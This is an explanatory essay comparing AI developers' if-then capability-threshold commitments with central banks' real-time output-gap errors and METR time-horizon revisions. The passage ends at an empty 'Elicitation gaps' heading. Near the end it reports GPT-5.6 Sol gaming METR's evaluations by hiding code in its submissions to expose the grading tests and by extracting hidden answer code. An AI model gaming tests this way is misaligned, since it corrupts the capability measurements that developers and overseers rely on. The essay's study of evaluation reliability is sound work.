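# Can AI developers safely scale until warning signs appear?

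## What it means to scale until a warning sign appears

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published policies for dangers that their models do not yet pose. The policies differ in detail, but in each the developer keeps training stronger models, tests them for a short list of dangerous abilities, and adds safeguards or stops once the tests show that a model has reached a level set in advance. The plan is attractive because nobody has to build heavy safeguards before they are needed. But if the tests detect a dangerous ability late, or the safeguards take too long to build, the developer will have passed the limit before acting on it. Central banks have worked with a similar plan for decades, trying to hold an economy near a limit that nobody can observe, using figures that arrive late and that statisticians later correct.

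Scaling means training successive models with more of whatever makes them capable, above all computing power. Better algorithms also count because they produce more capable models with the same computing power, and developers sometimes combine the two into one number. In a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup". Nobody can predict from that number what the next model will be able to do, so the plan relies on tests. A warning sign is any observation that the developer takes as evidence that its models are near or past a dangerous level of capability.

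### Conditional commitments and tripwires

The plan relies on a conditional commitment, in which the developer promises to take a stated protective step if a stated condition holds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, called this an "if-then commitment" in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development if it cannot keep the promise otherwise. Part of the appeal is political. Someone who expects dangerous models soon can sign the commitment because it should bring protection quickly, and someone who doubts they will ever come can sign the same text expecting it to require little beyond the testing.

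Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire capability. Developers mostly speak of a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which their policy calls for stronger safeguards or a stop. A follow-up paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), proposes criteria for choosing tripwire capabilities. The ability should be one that might emerge fairly soon, and there should be a plausible account of how it leads to harm. The mitigation should be hard enough to need preparation, because a developer can adopt an easy one straight away. The potential damage should be very large, with either a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. The description of the ability should be precise enough to guide the design of a test. The paper lists six candidates: two concern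 chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, one concerns mass persuasion, and one concerns the automation of AI research.

The primer's simplest weapons case involves a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. A model has the tripwire capability if its interactive advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. If a model has this capability, the developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting such advice. The developer may also store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions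 should neither deploy the model nor store it. Karnofsky thinks this would probably mean pausing development once warning signs appear, while the tripwire is still some way off.

To determine decisively whether a model has reached the tripwire, a developer would have to give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they could build a weapon. Nobody can responsibly run that experiment, so researchers must use substitutes, and the cheaper ones are less informative. They can give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. They can have a human expert play the model's part over a chat channel to learn which steps need the most help. Or they can ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which was the usual kind of test in 2024. A model that does badly on the questions is far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be near it.

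Karnofsky proposed the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes might still be harmless in the real world, but the developer would have no practical way left to find out, and should arguably act as though the danger were real. The commitment can also include a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once tests suggest that the model is fairly close to the tripwire.

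### Who has made such promises

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks of this kind by 2024 and still have them at the end of 2026. Anthropic's is at version 3.4, from July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but in May 2026 the company called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Other companies have followed with documents that vary considerably. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares twelve company policies, eight of which contain conditions for halting development.

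In August 2026, OpenAI applied a threshold of this kind to Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under its framework, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and set up monitoring of the model's actions during training, testing and use. It also said that it would bring in government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model. The company took these steps because it could not rule out the danger, which is a weaker condition than detecting it.

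Publishing a framework is also becoming a legal duty. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice under the AI Act must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million to publish a framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's.

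### What the plan assumes

The plan works only if five assumptions hold: the developer can specify the threshold, its tests measure the model accurately, the warning sign appears before the harm, the developer responds, and the response takes effect fast enough. Any one of these can fail while the other four hold.

To set a threshold, a developer must do more than name a danger. An early version of OpenAI's framework referred to a model that gives "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training, and Karnofsky pointed out that such wording leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever designs the test. Anthropic (2026) still faced this problem when it introduced version 3.0 of its policy, writing that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some of its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not say with confidence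 whether they had crossed it.

Accurate measurement depends on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability in a test. A model that fails a task with a plain prompt may succeed with a better prompt, further training or access to tools, so a careless test can understate what the model can do. Even developers that take testing seriously make this mistake. In an October 2024 entry in the policy's update log, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of having substantially understated the model's ability was low. Tests can also overstate a model's ability, since it may have memorised similar tasks from its training data.

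Whether the warning sign appears before the harm depends on how smoothly abilities grow. If an ability grows gradually, some test will detect it while it is still partial. If it arrives in one jump between two tests, the first test to detect it will be run on a model that already has it. Anthropic's first policy addressed this by calling for a buffer wide enough to cover a sixfold scale-up. The company said in the same log that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough forecasts. It judged the risk to be minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly, and added that it might need quantitative predictions later.

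How quickly a developer can respond to a warning sign depends partly on engineering. The Carnegie Endowment primer described reliable refusal of harmful requests as an open problem, with no guarantee of a solution by any given date. Securing models against theft can be even harder. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND that describes the level of security needed to stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". If a developer lacks the right safeguard when it needs one, it can hold back an unreleased model, but it can't recall weights it has already published.

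A developer must also be willing to pause. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as large as pausing development. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. The scores are based on documents, so they are weak evidence of how a company would behave under pressure, but they do show that many of the frameworks rule out little. Competition adds to the pressure not to pause. Karnofsky accepts in his primer that early commitments may need an escape clause for when a less careful rival is about to build something more capable. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its original promise to pause, and it now makes some of its commitments depend on what competitors do.

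### The same problem at a central bank

A central bank tries to keep inflation low and, in the United States, employment high. Its main tool is a short-term interest rate. Lower rates encourage borrowing and spending, which is welcome until firms run short of workers and capacity and start raising wages and prices faster. Policymakers therefore want the economy close to that limit but not beyond it, much as a developer wants the most capable model it can safely have.

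Nobody can observe the limit. It can be expressed as the natural rate of unemployment, the rate below which inflation tends to rise. Economists infer this rate from the past behaviour of prices and jobs, and it changes over time. Suppose unemployment stands at 5% and the bank believes the natural rate is 4%. The bank thinks unemployment can safely fall another percentage point. But if the natural rate has risen to 5.5%, the economy is already past its limit and the bank is still encouraging people to spend.

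The other common expression is the output gap, which is actual output minus the output the economy can sustain without rising inflation, as a percentage of that sustainable output. An economy that can sustain 1,000 billion dollars a year and produces 970 billion has an output gap of minus 3%. It has slack, so the bank can set low rates.

That minus 3% is a real-time estimate, made with only the data available when the bank had to decide. The US government publishes its first figure for a quarter's output about a month after the quarter ends and corrects it for years afterward. Suppose that two years later, statisticians have raised their figure for actual output to 980 billion and economists have lowered their estimate of sustainable output to 990 billion. The gap for the same period is now about minus 1%. The revision, which is the later estimate minus the real-time one, is 2 percentage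 points, so most of the slack on which the bank based its decision never existed. An AI developer faces a similar revision when better elicitation gets a higher score from an old model than the tests did at its release.

Besides the error, the bank faces two delays. Suppose output passes its sustainable level in January, but the bank's figures first show this in July. The detection lag, the time from a change until the decision-maker's measurements show it, is six months. The bank raises rates at once, but households and firms take time to adjust, and spending slows only in the following July. The response lag, the time from seeing the signal until the protective step takes effect, is twelve months. For an AI developer, the detection lag is the time from when a model learns a dangerous ability until a test reveals it, and the response lag is the time from that test result until a safeguard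 is working.

Overshoot is how far past the threshold the system has gone when the response takes effect. If the output gap rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, a combined lag of eighteen months produces an overshoot of 1.8 points. The bank can avoid this by acting while its figures still show a gap of minus 1.8%. That distance below the estimated threshold is the safety margin, and how large it needs to be depends on the two lags, the speed of change and the likely error in the estimate.

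Acting early also has downsides. A false alarm is a signal that leads to disruptive action when the threshold is not near. Suppose the bank estimates the gap at plus 1% and raises rates, but later data put it at minus 3%. If the higher rates push unemployment from 5% to 6% in a workforce of 10 million, 100,000 more people are unemployed because of a measurement error. For a developer, a false alarm might mean delaying a model by three months when it proves harmless. A wider safety margin makes overshoots smaller but false alarms more frequent.

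## The Federal Reserve's misjudged output gap in the 1970s

At the start of the 1970s, officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, thought they had a wide safety margin. Output had grown by an average of 4.2% a year from 1950 to 1969. The president's Council of Economic Advisers produced the official estimates of potential output, the level the economy could sustain. It had assumed that potential output would grow by 4% a year, and in 1970 it raised that figure to 4.3%. It also took the natural rate of unemployment to be 4%.

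Both assumptions were too optimistic. Productivity growth had begun to slow in the late 1960s, and output grew by only 2.8% a year from 1970 to 1998. By the late 1990s, government economists estimated that the natural rate of unemployment in the early 1970s had been about 6%. In *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, Orphanides (2000) used official publications from the period to find out what a policymaker could have known in each quarter.

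### Slack that was not there

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the Federal Reserve's interest rate, met on August 18, 1970, as a recession was ending and inflation was still above 4%. Near the end of the meeting, the members split six to six between lowering rates further and leaving policy roughly as it was. One governor argued for lower rates because the staff forecast that output in the second quarter of 1971 would still be 5.5% to 6% below potential. The committee lowered rates. The forecast was quite accurate when judged by the estimates of potential output available at the time. In hindsight, most of the slack did not exist, and later estimates put output back at its trend by early 1972.

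Orphanides compared the official real-time output gap with estimates from 1999 and found that the overstatement of slack grew from about 2 percentage points in 1969 to more than 10 in 1975. Up to 5 points of the 1975 error arose because statisticians had underestimated actual output. The rest came from overestimating potential output. An error in the assumed growth rate of potential output accumulates. If officials assume 4.3% a year and the true rate is 3%, their estimate of the level is about 6.5% too high after five years.

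Officials lowered their growth assumption slowly, to 4% in 1974, 3.75% in 1976, 3.5% in 1977 and 3% in 1979. Outside experts gave them little reason to move faster. Peter Clark, whose work led to a large correction in 1977, recalled that researchers between 1964 and 1974 had argued over methods but had "very little disagreement about the estimates themselves". The researchers had all learned from the same two decades of fast growth, so their agreement was weak evidence that the estimates were right.

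### How a wrong gap becomes a wrong interest rate

The effect of such an error on policy can be worked out with the Taylor rule, a formula for the interest rate that John Taylor of Stanford University proposed in 1993. The Federal Reserve of the 1970s could not have followed it, but economists use it to judge past decisions. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, thought that no central bank could apply such a formula mechanically. The rule is:

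R = r* + π + 0.5(π − π*) + 0.5y

Here R is the short-term interest rate that the central bank should set. In the United States this is the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight. r* is the equilibrium real interest rate, the rate after subtracting inflation at which policy neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. π is inflation over the past year, π* is the inflation target, and y is the output gap in percent. Taylor set both r* and π* at 2%. Inflation appears twice in the formula, so when it rises by one point, the prescribed rate rises by 1.5 points and the real rate goes up.

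Suppose that inflation is 5% and the bank's real-time estimate of the output gap is minus 5%. The rule gives an interest rate of 2 + 5 + 1.5 − 2.5, or 6%. If the true gap is zero, the last term disappears and the rate should be 8.5%. The bank's 5-point error, multiplied by the coefficient of 0.5, makes the rate 2.5 points too low. The real rate is 1% when it should be 3.5%, and the bank is stimulating an economy that has no slack.

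Taylor (1999), in *A Historical Analysis of Monetary Policy Rules*, had earlier used revised data to compare the rule with the Federal Reserve's actual decisions. He found that policy in the 1970s was systematically looser than the rule prescribed, and inferred that following the rule would have steered the Federal Reserve away from inflation. Orphanides repeated the comparison with the figures published in each quarter from late 1968 to the end of 1979, and most of the difference disappeared. The error in the output gap alone lowered the interest rate the rule prescribed by about 1 percentage point in 1969 and by more than 5 points in 1975. A policymaker who followed this well-regarded rule using the data available at the time would have done roughly what the Federal Reserve did.

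In 1976, however, the federal funds rate was consistently about 2 percentage points above the rate the rule prescribed. The rule would have prescribed the higher rate if the committee had believed potential output was 4% below the official figure. In January 1977 the government lowered its estimate for 1976 by that amount, so policymakers may have anticipated the revision.

The rule also shows where inflation ends up if the error persists. Inflation can settle only when the real rate is back at r*, which requires the two terms with coefficients of 0.5 to cancel out. If the bank estimates a gap of minus 6% when the true gap is zero, they cancel when inflation is 6 points above target, or 8% for a bank aiming for 2%.

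### The end-of-sample problem

Better statistical methods might have caught the slowdown earlier. *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2001) tested eight methods on US data for 1966 to 1997. Each splits output into a trend, which stands for potential output, and a deviation from that trend, the output gap.

Three of the methods fit a fixed shape to the data: a straight line, a straight line with a bend at the end of 1973, and a quadratic curve. The bend enters the real-time estimates only from 1977, because nobody could reasonably have identified it sooner. The Hodrick-Prescott filter lets the trend curve gradually. The Watson and Harvey-Clark models treat the trend and the cycle as separate processes with their own random shocks. Watson's trend has a constant average growth rate, while the growth rate in the Harvey-Clark model can drift. Kuttner's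 model adds inflation data to Watson's, and the Gerlach-Smets model adds inflation data to the Harvey-Clark model.

Orphanides and van Norden calculated the gap in three ways for every quarter and every method. For the first quarter of 1975, for example, the real-time estimate uses the output series as the government had published it by then. The quasi-real estimate uses the corrected series, as it stood in early 2000, but only up to the same quarter. The final estimate uses the whole corrected series, including later quarters. The real-time and quasi-real estimates therefore differ because the data were corrected, while the quasi-real and final estimates differ because the final one has the hindsight of knowing how output later developed.

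The table below shows the results for all eight methods. The size of the final gap is its standard deviation, and the revisions are root mean squares, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight. These three columns are in percentage points. The difference between the two revision columns may not equal the effect of hindsight, because errors can partly offset each other. Persistence is the correlation between one quarter's revision and the next quarter's.

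| Method | Size of final gap | Total revision | Revision from corrected data | Persistence | Quarters with wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear trend | 3.87 | 5.12 | 1.44 | 0.91 | 49% |
| Breaking trend | 2.58 | 1.78 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 22% |
| Quadratic trend | 2.72 | 2.91 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 35% |
| Hodrick-Prescott | 1.65 | 1.83 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 41% |
| Watson | 2.37 | 2.78 | 1.19 | 0.89 | 42% |
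| Kuttner (with inflation) | 3.63 | 3.97 | 1.14 | 0.92 | 49% |
| Harvey-Clark | 2.17 | 1.82 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 34% |
| Gerlach-Smets (with inflation) | 1.95 | 2.17 | 2.05 | 0.80 | 41% |

With six of the eight methods, the typical revision was larger than the typical gap. With five, the real-time estimate had the wrong sign more than 40% of the time, so it showed slack in an overheated economy or the reverse. At the low point of the 1975 recession, the linear trend method gave a real-time gap of about minus 10%, but the final estimate for that quarter is roughly zero.

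Corrected data account for the smaller part of the revisions in every method except Gerlach-Smets, whose estimated parameters were very unstable. The larger part comes from the end-of-sample problem. An economist can draw a trend through the middle of a series using the years on both sides, but policymakers always work at the end, where there are only earlier years to use. Suppose output has grown by 4% a year for two decades and then grows by 2% for three years. Measured against the old trend, the gap is now about minus 6%. If growth then recovers and output catches up, the slack was real. If growth stays at 2%, the trend itself had changed, and an economist looking back will draw a flatter line on which the gap is close to zero. The figures available after three years are consistent with both explanations, so even perfect output statistics would not have shown which was correct.

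The errors also fade slowly. With a persistence of 0.92, about half of an error remains after two years, so a committee that waits another quarter or two for confirmation will mostly see the same error again.

Estimates around business-cycle peaks matter most to anyone relying on a warning sign, because an economy tends to be furthest above its limit then. Each of the eight methods underestimated the gap at those peaks on average, all but the breaking trend by more than 1.5 percentage points.

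These were mechanical applications of simple models. A central bank's staff can draw on far more information, but it did not help much. For the 1980s and early 1990s, revisions to the Federal Reserve staff's estimates had a typical size of 2.84 points, compared with 2.44 for the gap itself. The revisions understate the problem because they measure the real-time figure against a later estimate, which may be wrong too. In the Harvey-Clark and Gerlach-Smets models, the 95% confidence interval around the final estimate of the gap includes zero in virtually every quarter from 1966 to 1997, so thirty years of data were not enough to establish whether the economy had been above or below its potential in a given quarter.

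### Why inflation data did not help

Using inflation to estimate the output gap did not make the estimates more reliable in these comparisons. The Kuttner and Gerlach-Smets models add a Phillips curve, an equation that links changes in inflation to the output gap, because accelerating prices mean the economy is probably above its limit, whatever the trend line suggests. Kuttner's typical revision was 3.97 points, compared with 2.78 for Watson's model, which ignores inflation. Gerlach-Smets also did worse than Harvey-Clark.

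Using inflation to estimate the gap requires estimating how strongly inflation responds to the gap, and with what delay. Kuttner's version adds eight parameters and the Gerlach-Smets version six, all estimated from the same short history. If the parameters are treated as known, the inflation data help, and the average standard error of the gap falls from 2.32 points in Harvey-Clark to 1.93 in Gerlach-Smets. Once the calculation includes uncertainty about the parameters, the error is 2.46 points in Harvey-Clark and 8.78 in Gerlach-Smets, because the relationship between inflation and the gap was estimated too imprecisely for the inflation data to help.

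Orphanides and van Norden found in *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates* that many final estimates of the output gap appear quite useful for predicting inflation, but real-time estimates made with the same methods predict it much less well. A researcher who tests an indicator on revised data can therefore easily trust it too much.

### Other explanations of the 1970s

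Economists still disagree about how much of the inflation came from this measurement error. A prominent alternative explanation is that the Federal Reserve responded too weakly to inflation. Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler estimated that before 1979 it raised its interest rate by only about 0.75 to 0.8 points for each one-point rise in expected inflation. If so, the real rate fell whenever expected inflation rose, which made borrowing cheaper when higher real rates were needed to curb inflation.

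That estimate relies on revised data. Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, redid it with the forecasts that staff had prepared for the committee. The response to expected inflation changed little, from 1.64 before Paul Volcker became chairman in August 1979 to 1.80 afterwards, while the response to the output gap fell by about half, from 0.57 to 0.27. In the 1970s, inflation was rising while slack appeared to be growing, and policymakers reacted to both. Replacing their estimate of the gap with a revised one removes the slack from the data, leaving only an interest rate that hardly kept up with inflation. Orphanides reproduced the effect by leaving the gap out of the equation, which lowered the inflation response to 0.94.

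The argument is good, but its numbers are imprecise. The estimate of 1.64 has a standard error of 0.38 and is based on 52 quarters of data, so a response of one or slightly less is hard to rule out. Taking his estimates at face value, Orphanides calculated that an average gap error of 4.9 points added about 4.4 points to inflation. The same error would have added only 1.7 points under the post-1979 policy, because that policy responded less to the gap.

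President Nixon's White House recordings show him pressing Arthur Burns, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, for easier money before the 1972 election. This political pressure may help explain the timing of loose policy in 1971 and 1972. It does not explain why policy was loose again in 1977, well after Nixon had left office, or why academic estimates of potential output were as optimistic as the government's. Researchers have also found a very similar pattern of errors in Britain's official gap estimates, which suggests a shared failure to notice the productivity slowdown. The two explanations are compatible, because it is easier to give in to a president who wants lower rates when the official figures show plenty of slack.

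Another possible explanation, that policymakers had the wrong theory, fits the beginning of the period better than the 1970s. In the 1960s many economists believed that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation, and a government that believed this might choose inflation on purpose. But Burns and Herbert Stein, a member and later chairman of Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers, had both rejected the permanent trade-off by the end of the 1960s. Stein later called the belief in a 4% natural rate of unemployment "the most serious error of the Nixon CEA", and Burns also pointed to the higher natural rate and slower productivity growth. Both men had reason to blame a measurement error rather than something less flattering, but the committee's records from 1970 support their account.

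Some economists give policy a much smaller role. Gordon (2005), in *What Caused the Decline in US Business Cycle Volatility?*, disputes that better monetary policy helped make later business cycles milder. He credits much of the change to supply shocks (sudden changes in costs, such as a jump in the price of oil), which turned from harmful to helpful. Oil clearly made the inflation of 1974 worse, as Orphanides accepts, but it cannot have started the inflation, which had been rising since the second half of the 1960s.

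The gap error seems the best explanation of why loose policy looked reasonable to the people who chose it, but it explains less well why they tolerated years of visible inflation. They did so partly because they feared acting on a false alarm. In March 1979, with inflation high, many committee members thought a recession was likely to begin by early 1980. The committee voted six to four to leave policy unchanged, with the four dissenters favoring tighter policy. The economy grew in every quarter of 1979 while inflation got worse. The committee began to raise rates in July, and under Volcker it kept raising them even though it thought a recession was under way. Volcker told Congress in February 1980 that policymakers had usually worried more about near-term weakness than about future inflation.

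### Payroll revisions from 2024 to 2026

Large revisions still happen, even to figures much easier to measure than potential output. Each month the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the number of jobs from a survey of employers. Once a year it corrects the figure for March using the tax records that nearly all employers file for unemployment insurance. For March 2024, the correction lowered the estimate by 598,000 jobs, or 0.4% of the total, according to the bureau's *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025).

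The next correction was larger. In February 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) lowered the March 2025 jobs figure by 862,000, or 0.5%, compared with an average correction of 0.2% over the previous ten years. The correction came eleven months after the month it covered. The problem then seemed to ease, as the preliminary correction for March 2026 is only 79,000 jobs, or 0.1%, according to the Bureau's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026). The final figure is due in February 2027.

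An error of half a percent in the level of employment is large relative to the monthly change, which policymakers also watch. Reuters reported that the February 2026 revision cut job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, or from about 49,000 a month to 15,000. The early figures had made the economy look stronger than it was, the opposite of the mistake in the 1970s. This error was also easier to correct than a misjudgment of potential output, which can never be counted directly, because tax records eventually provide something close to a full count of jobs.

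Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, urged his colleagues to cut rates before the final number was released. In a statement anticipating the revision, quoted in OPB's *U.S. unexpectedly adds 130,000 jobs in January after a weak 2025* (2026), he said that the job market did "not remotely look" healthy.

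## How AI capability measures are revised

The Bureau of Labor Statistics can use tax records to correct its payroll figures within a year. AI has no comparable record, because nobody can later count what a model could do when it was released. Researchers revise old capability figures only when they change the tests or statistical methods behind them. They have done both repeatedly since 2025, and some of the revisions are large.

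The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which describes a model's ability by how long the tasks it can do would take a human. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One short task is to pick out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. A longer one is to make a program for testing stock trades run thirty times faster, which takes a person eight hours.

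METR first pays experienced professionals to attempt the tasks while being timed, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as a four-hour task, since four is the square root of 2 × 8. When METR has no usable human time for a task, a researcher or outside expert estimates one.

The model then attempts each task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

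p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half. Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

Suppose a model passes 94% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, 80% at one-hour tasks, 50% at four-hour tasks and 20% at 16-hour tasks. A curve with h = 4 hours and β = 1 fits these results almost exactly. The 80% time horizon, the task length at which p is 0.8, is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or one hour in this example. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Which horizon matters depends on the danger, because an attacker who can try a hundred times needs only an occasional success, while a model that runs a long research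 project by itself has to be reliable.

METR gets a confidence interval by repeating the calculation thousands of times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They had more confidence in this trend than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's estimate together and leaves the growth rate much the same.

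### The same models in later vintages

Economists call each dated version of a data series a vintage, and compare vintages to see how far off the early figures were. Versions of METR's series can be compared in the same way. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. It then recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

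| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

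Most of the new estimates lie inside the old intervals, though the one for the later GPT-4 falls just below its old interval. The overall pattern matters more than any single change. Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which made the trend steeper and cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. A developer would now expect models to take about 13 months, rather than about 16, to go from four hours to 32, which is three doublings.

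METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity. Unlike a payroll correction, then, the revision doesn't bring the figure closer to a known total. METR considers the new suite better, and it probably is, but another set of tasks could change the estimates again.

METR made a second revision within five weeks, this time to correct a mistake. Its fitting procedure included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The correction, made on March 3, lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

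Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the models affected. METR published its first estimate for the model on February 20, and the corrected figure is 11 hours 59 minutes. The cut was at most 20%, so the first figure can't have been above 15 hours. The estimated horizon of the older Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes in version 1.0 to 320 in version 1.1. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which is based on METR's data file as of October 2026, gives a lower figure of about 4.9 hours, or 294 minutes.

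### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models pass nearly everything in it. The enlarged suite, version 1.1, came close to this point almost at once. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described it as nearly saturated.

The formula shows why this makes the estimates worse. A model with a four-hour horizon is tested on many tasks shorter than four hours and a fair number longer, so the data fix the point where its curve crosses 50%. Now suppose a stronger model passes 80% of its attempts at eight-hour tasks, and the suite has few longer tasks. If β is 1, its horizon is 32 hours. If β is 0.6, it is 81 hours. The results on long tasks are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed steepness of the curve.

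The curve's steepness depends partly on tasks too short to be relevant to the horizon. In a March note on the method, METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. This happened because occasional failures on trivial tasks had flattened the curve and moved the crossing point to longer tasks.

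Other defensible choices change the figure just as much. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, so the high scores may well be real. METR also calculated that about 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true value, so a task listed at 16 hours could easily take four. With errors this large, the longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. Allowing for that could lower the figure for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that this adjustment is very uncertain.

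If a developer had promised stronger safeguards at a horizon of ten hours, Opus 4.6 would have reached that threshold on the headline figure of 12 hours, but not on the private tasks alone. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, so the top is about twelve times the bottom. For o3 in version 1.1, the ratio is less than three. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but did conclude that forecasts made in January had been much too cautious.

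Measures of AI capability have a problem close to the end-of-sample problem in estimates of the output gap, because the newest figure is the least certain and the one decisions depend on. A safety threshold concerns abilities that earlier models lacked, so a model that might cross it will usually be near the limit of what the test suite can measure. Estimates of the output gap improve as later data arrive, but improving a capability estimate requires somebody to build longer tasks and, ideally, pay people to complete them.

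In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. This was at the upper end of what its tasks could measure. The interval is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but it understates the uncertainty because resampling the existing tasks can't account for harder ones that METR had not yet built. METR added the result to its public page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on May 8, about two months after the test, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In August the page still had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, because METR has limited capacity and does not promise to cover every model.

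Estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June ranged even more widely. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon is about 11.3 hours if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

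METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-run trend, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. The conclusion was probably right in this case. But reasoning from the trend depends on progress being smooth, so it would miss a sudden jump in capability, which is when a developer most needs a working test.

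### Elicitation gaps

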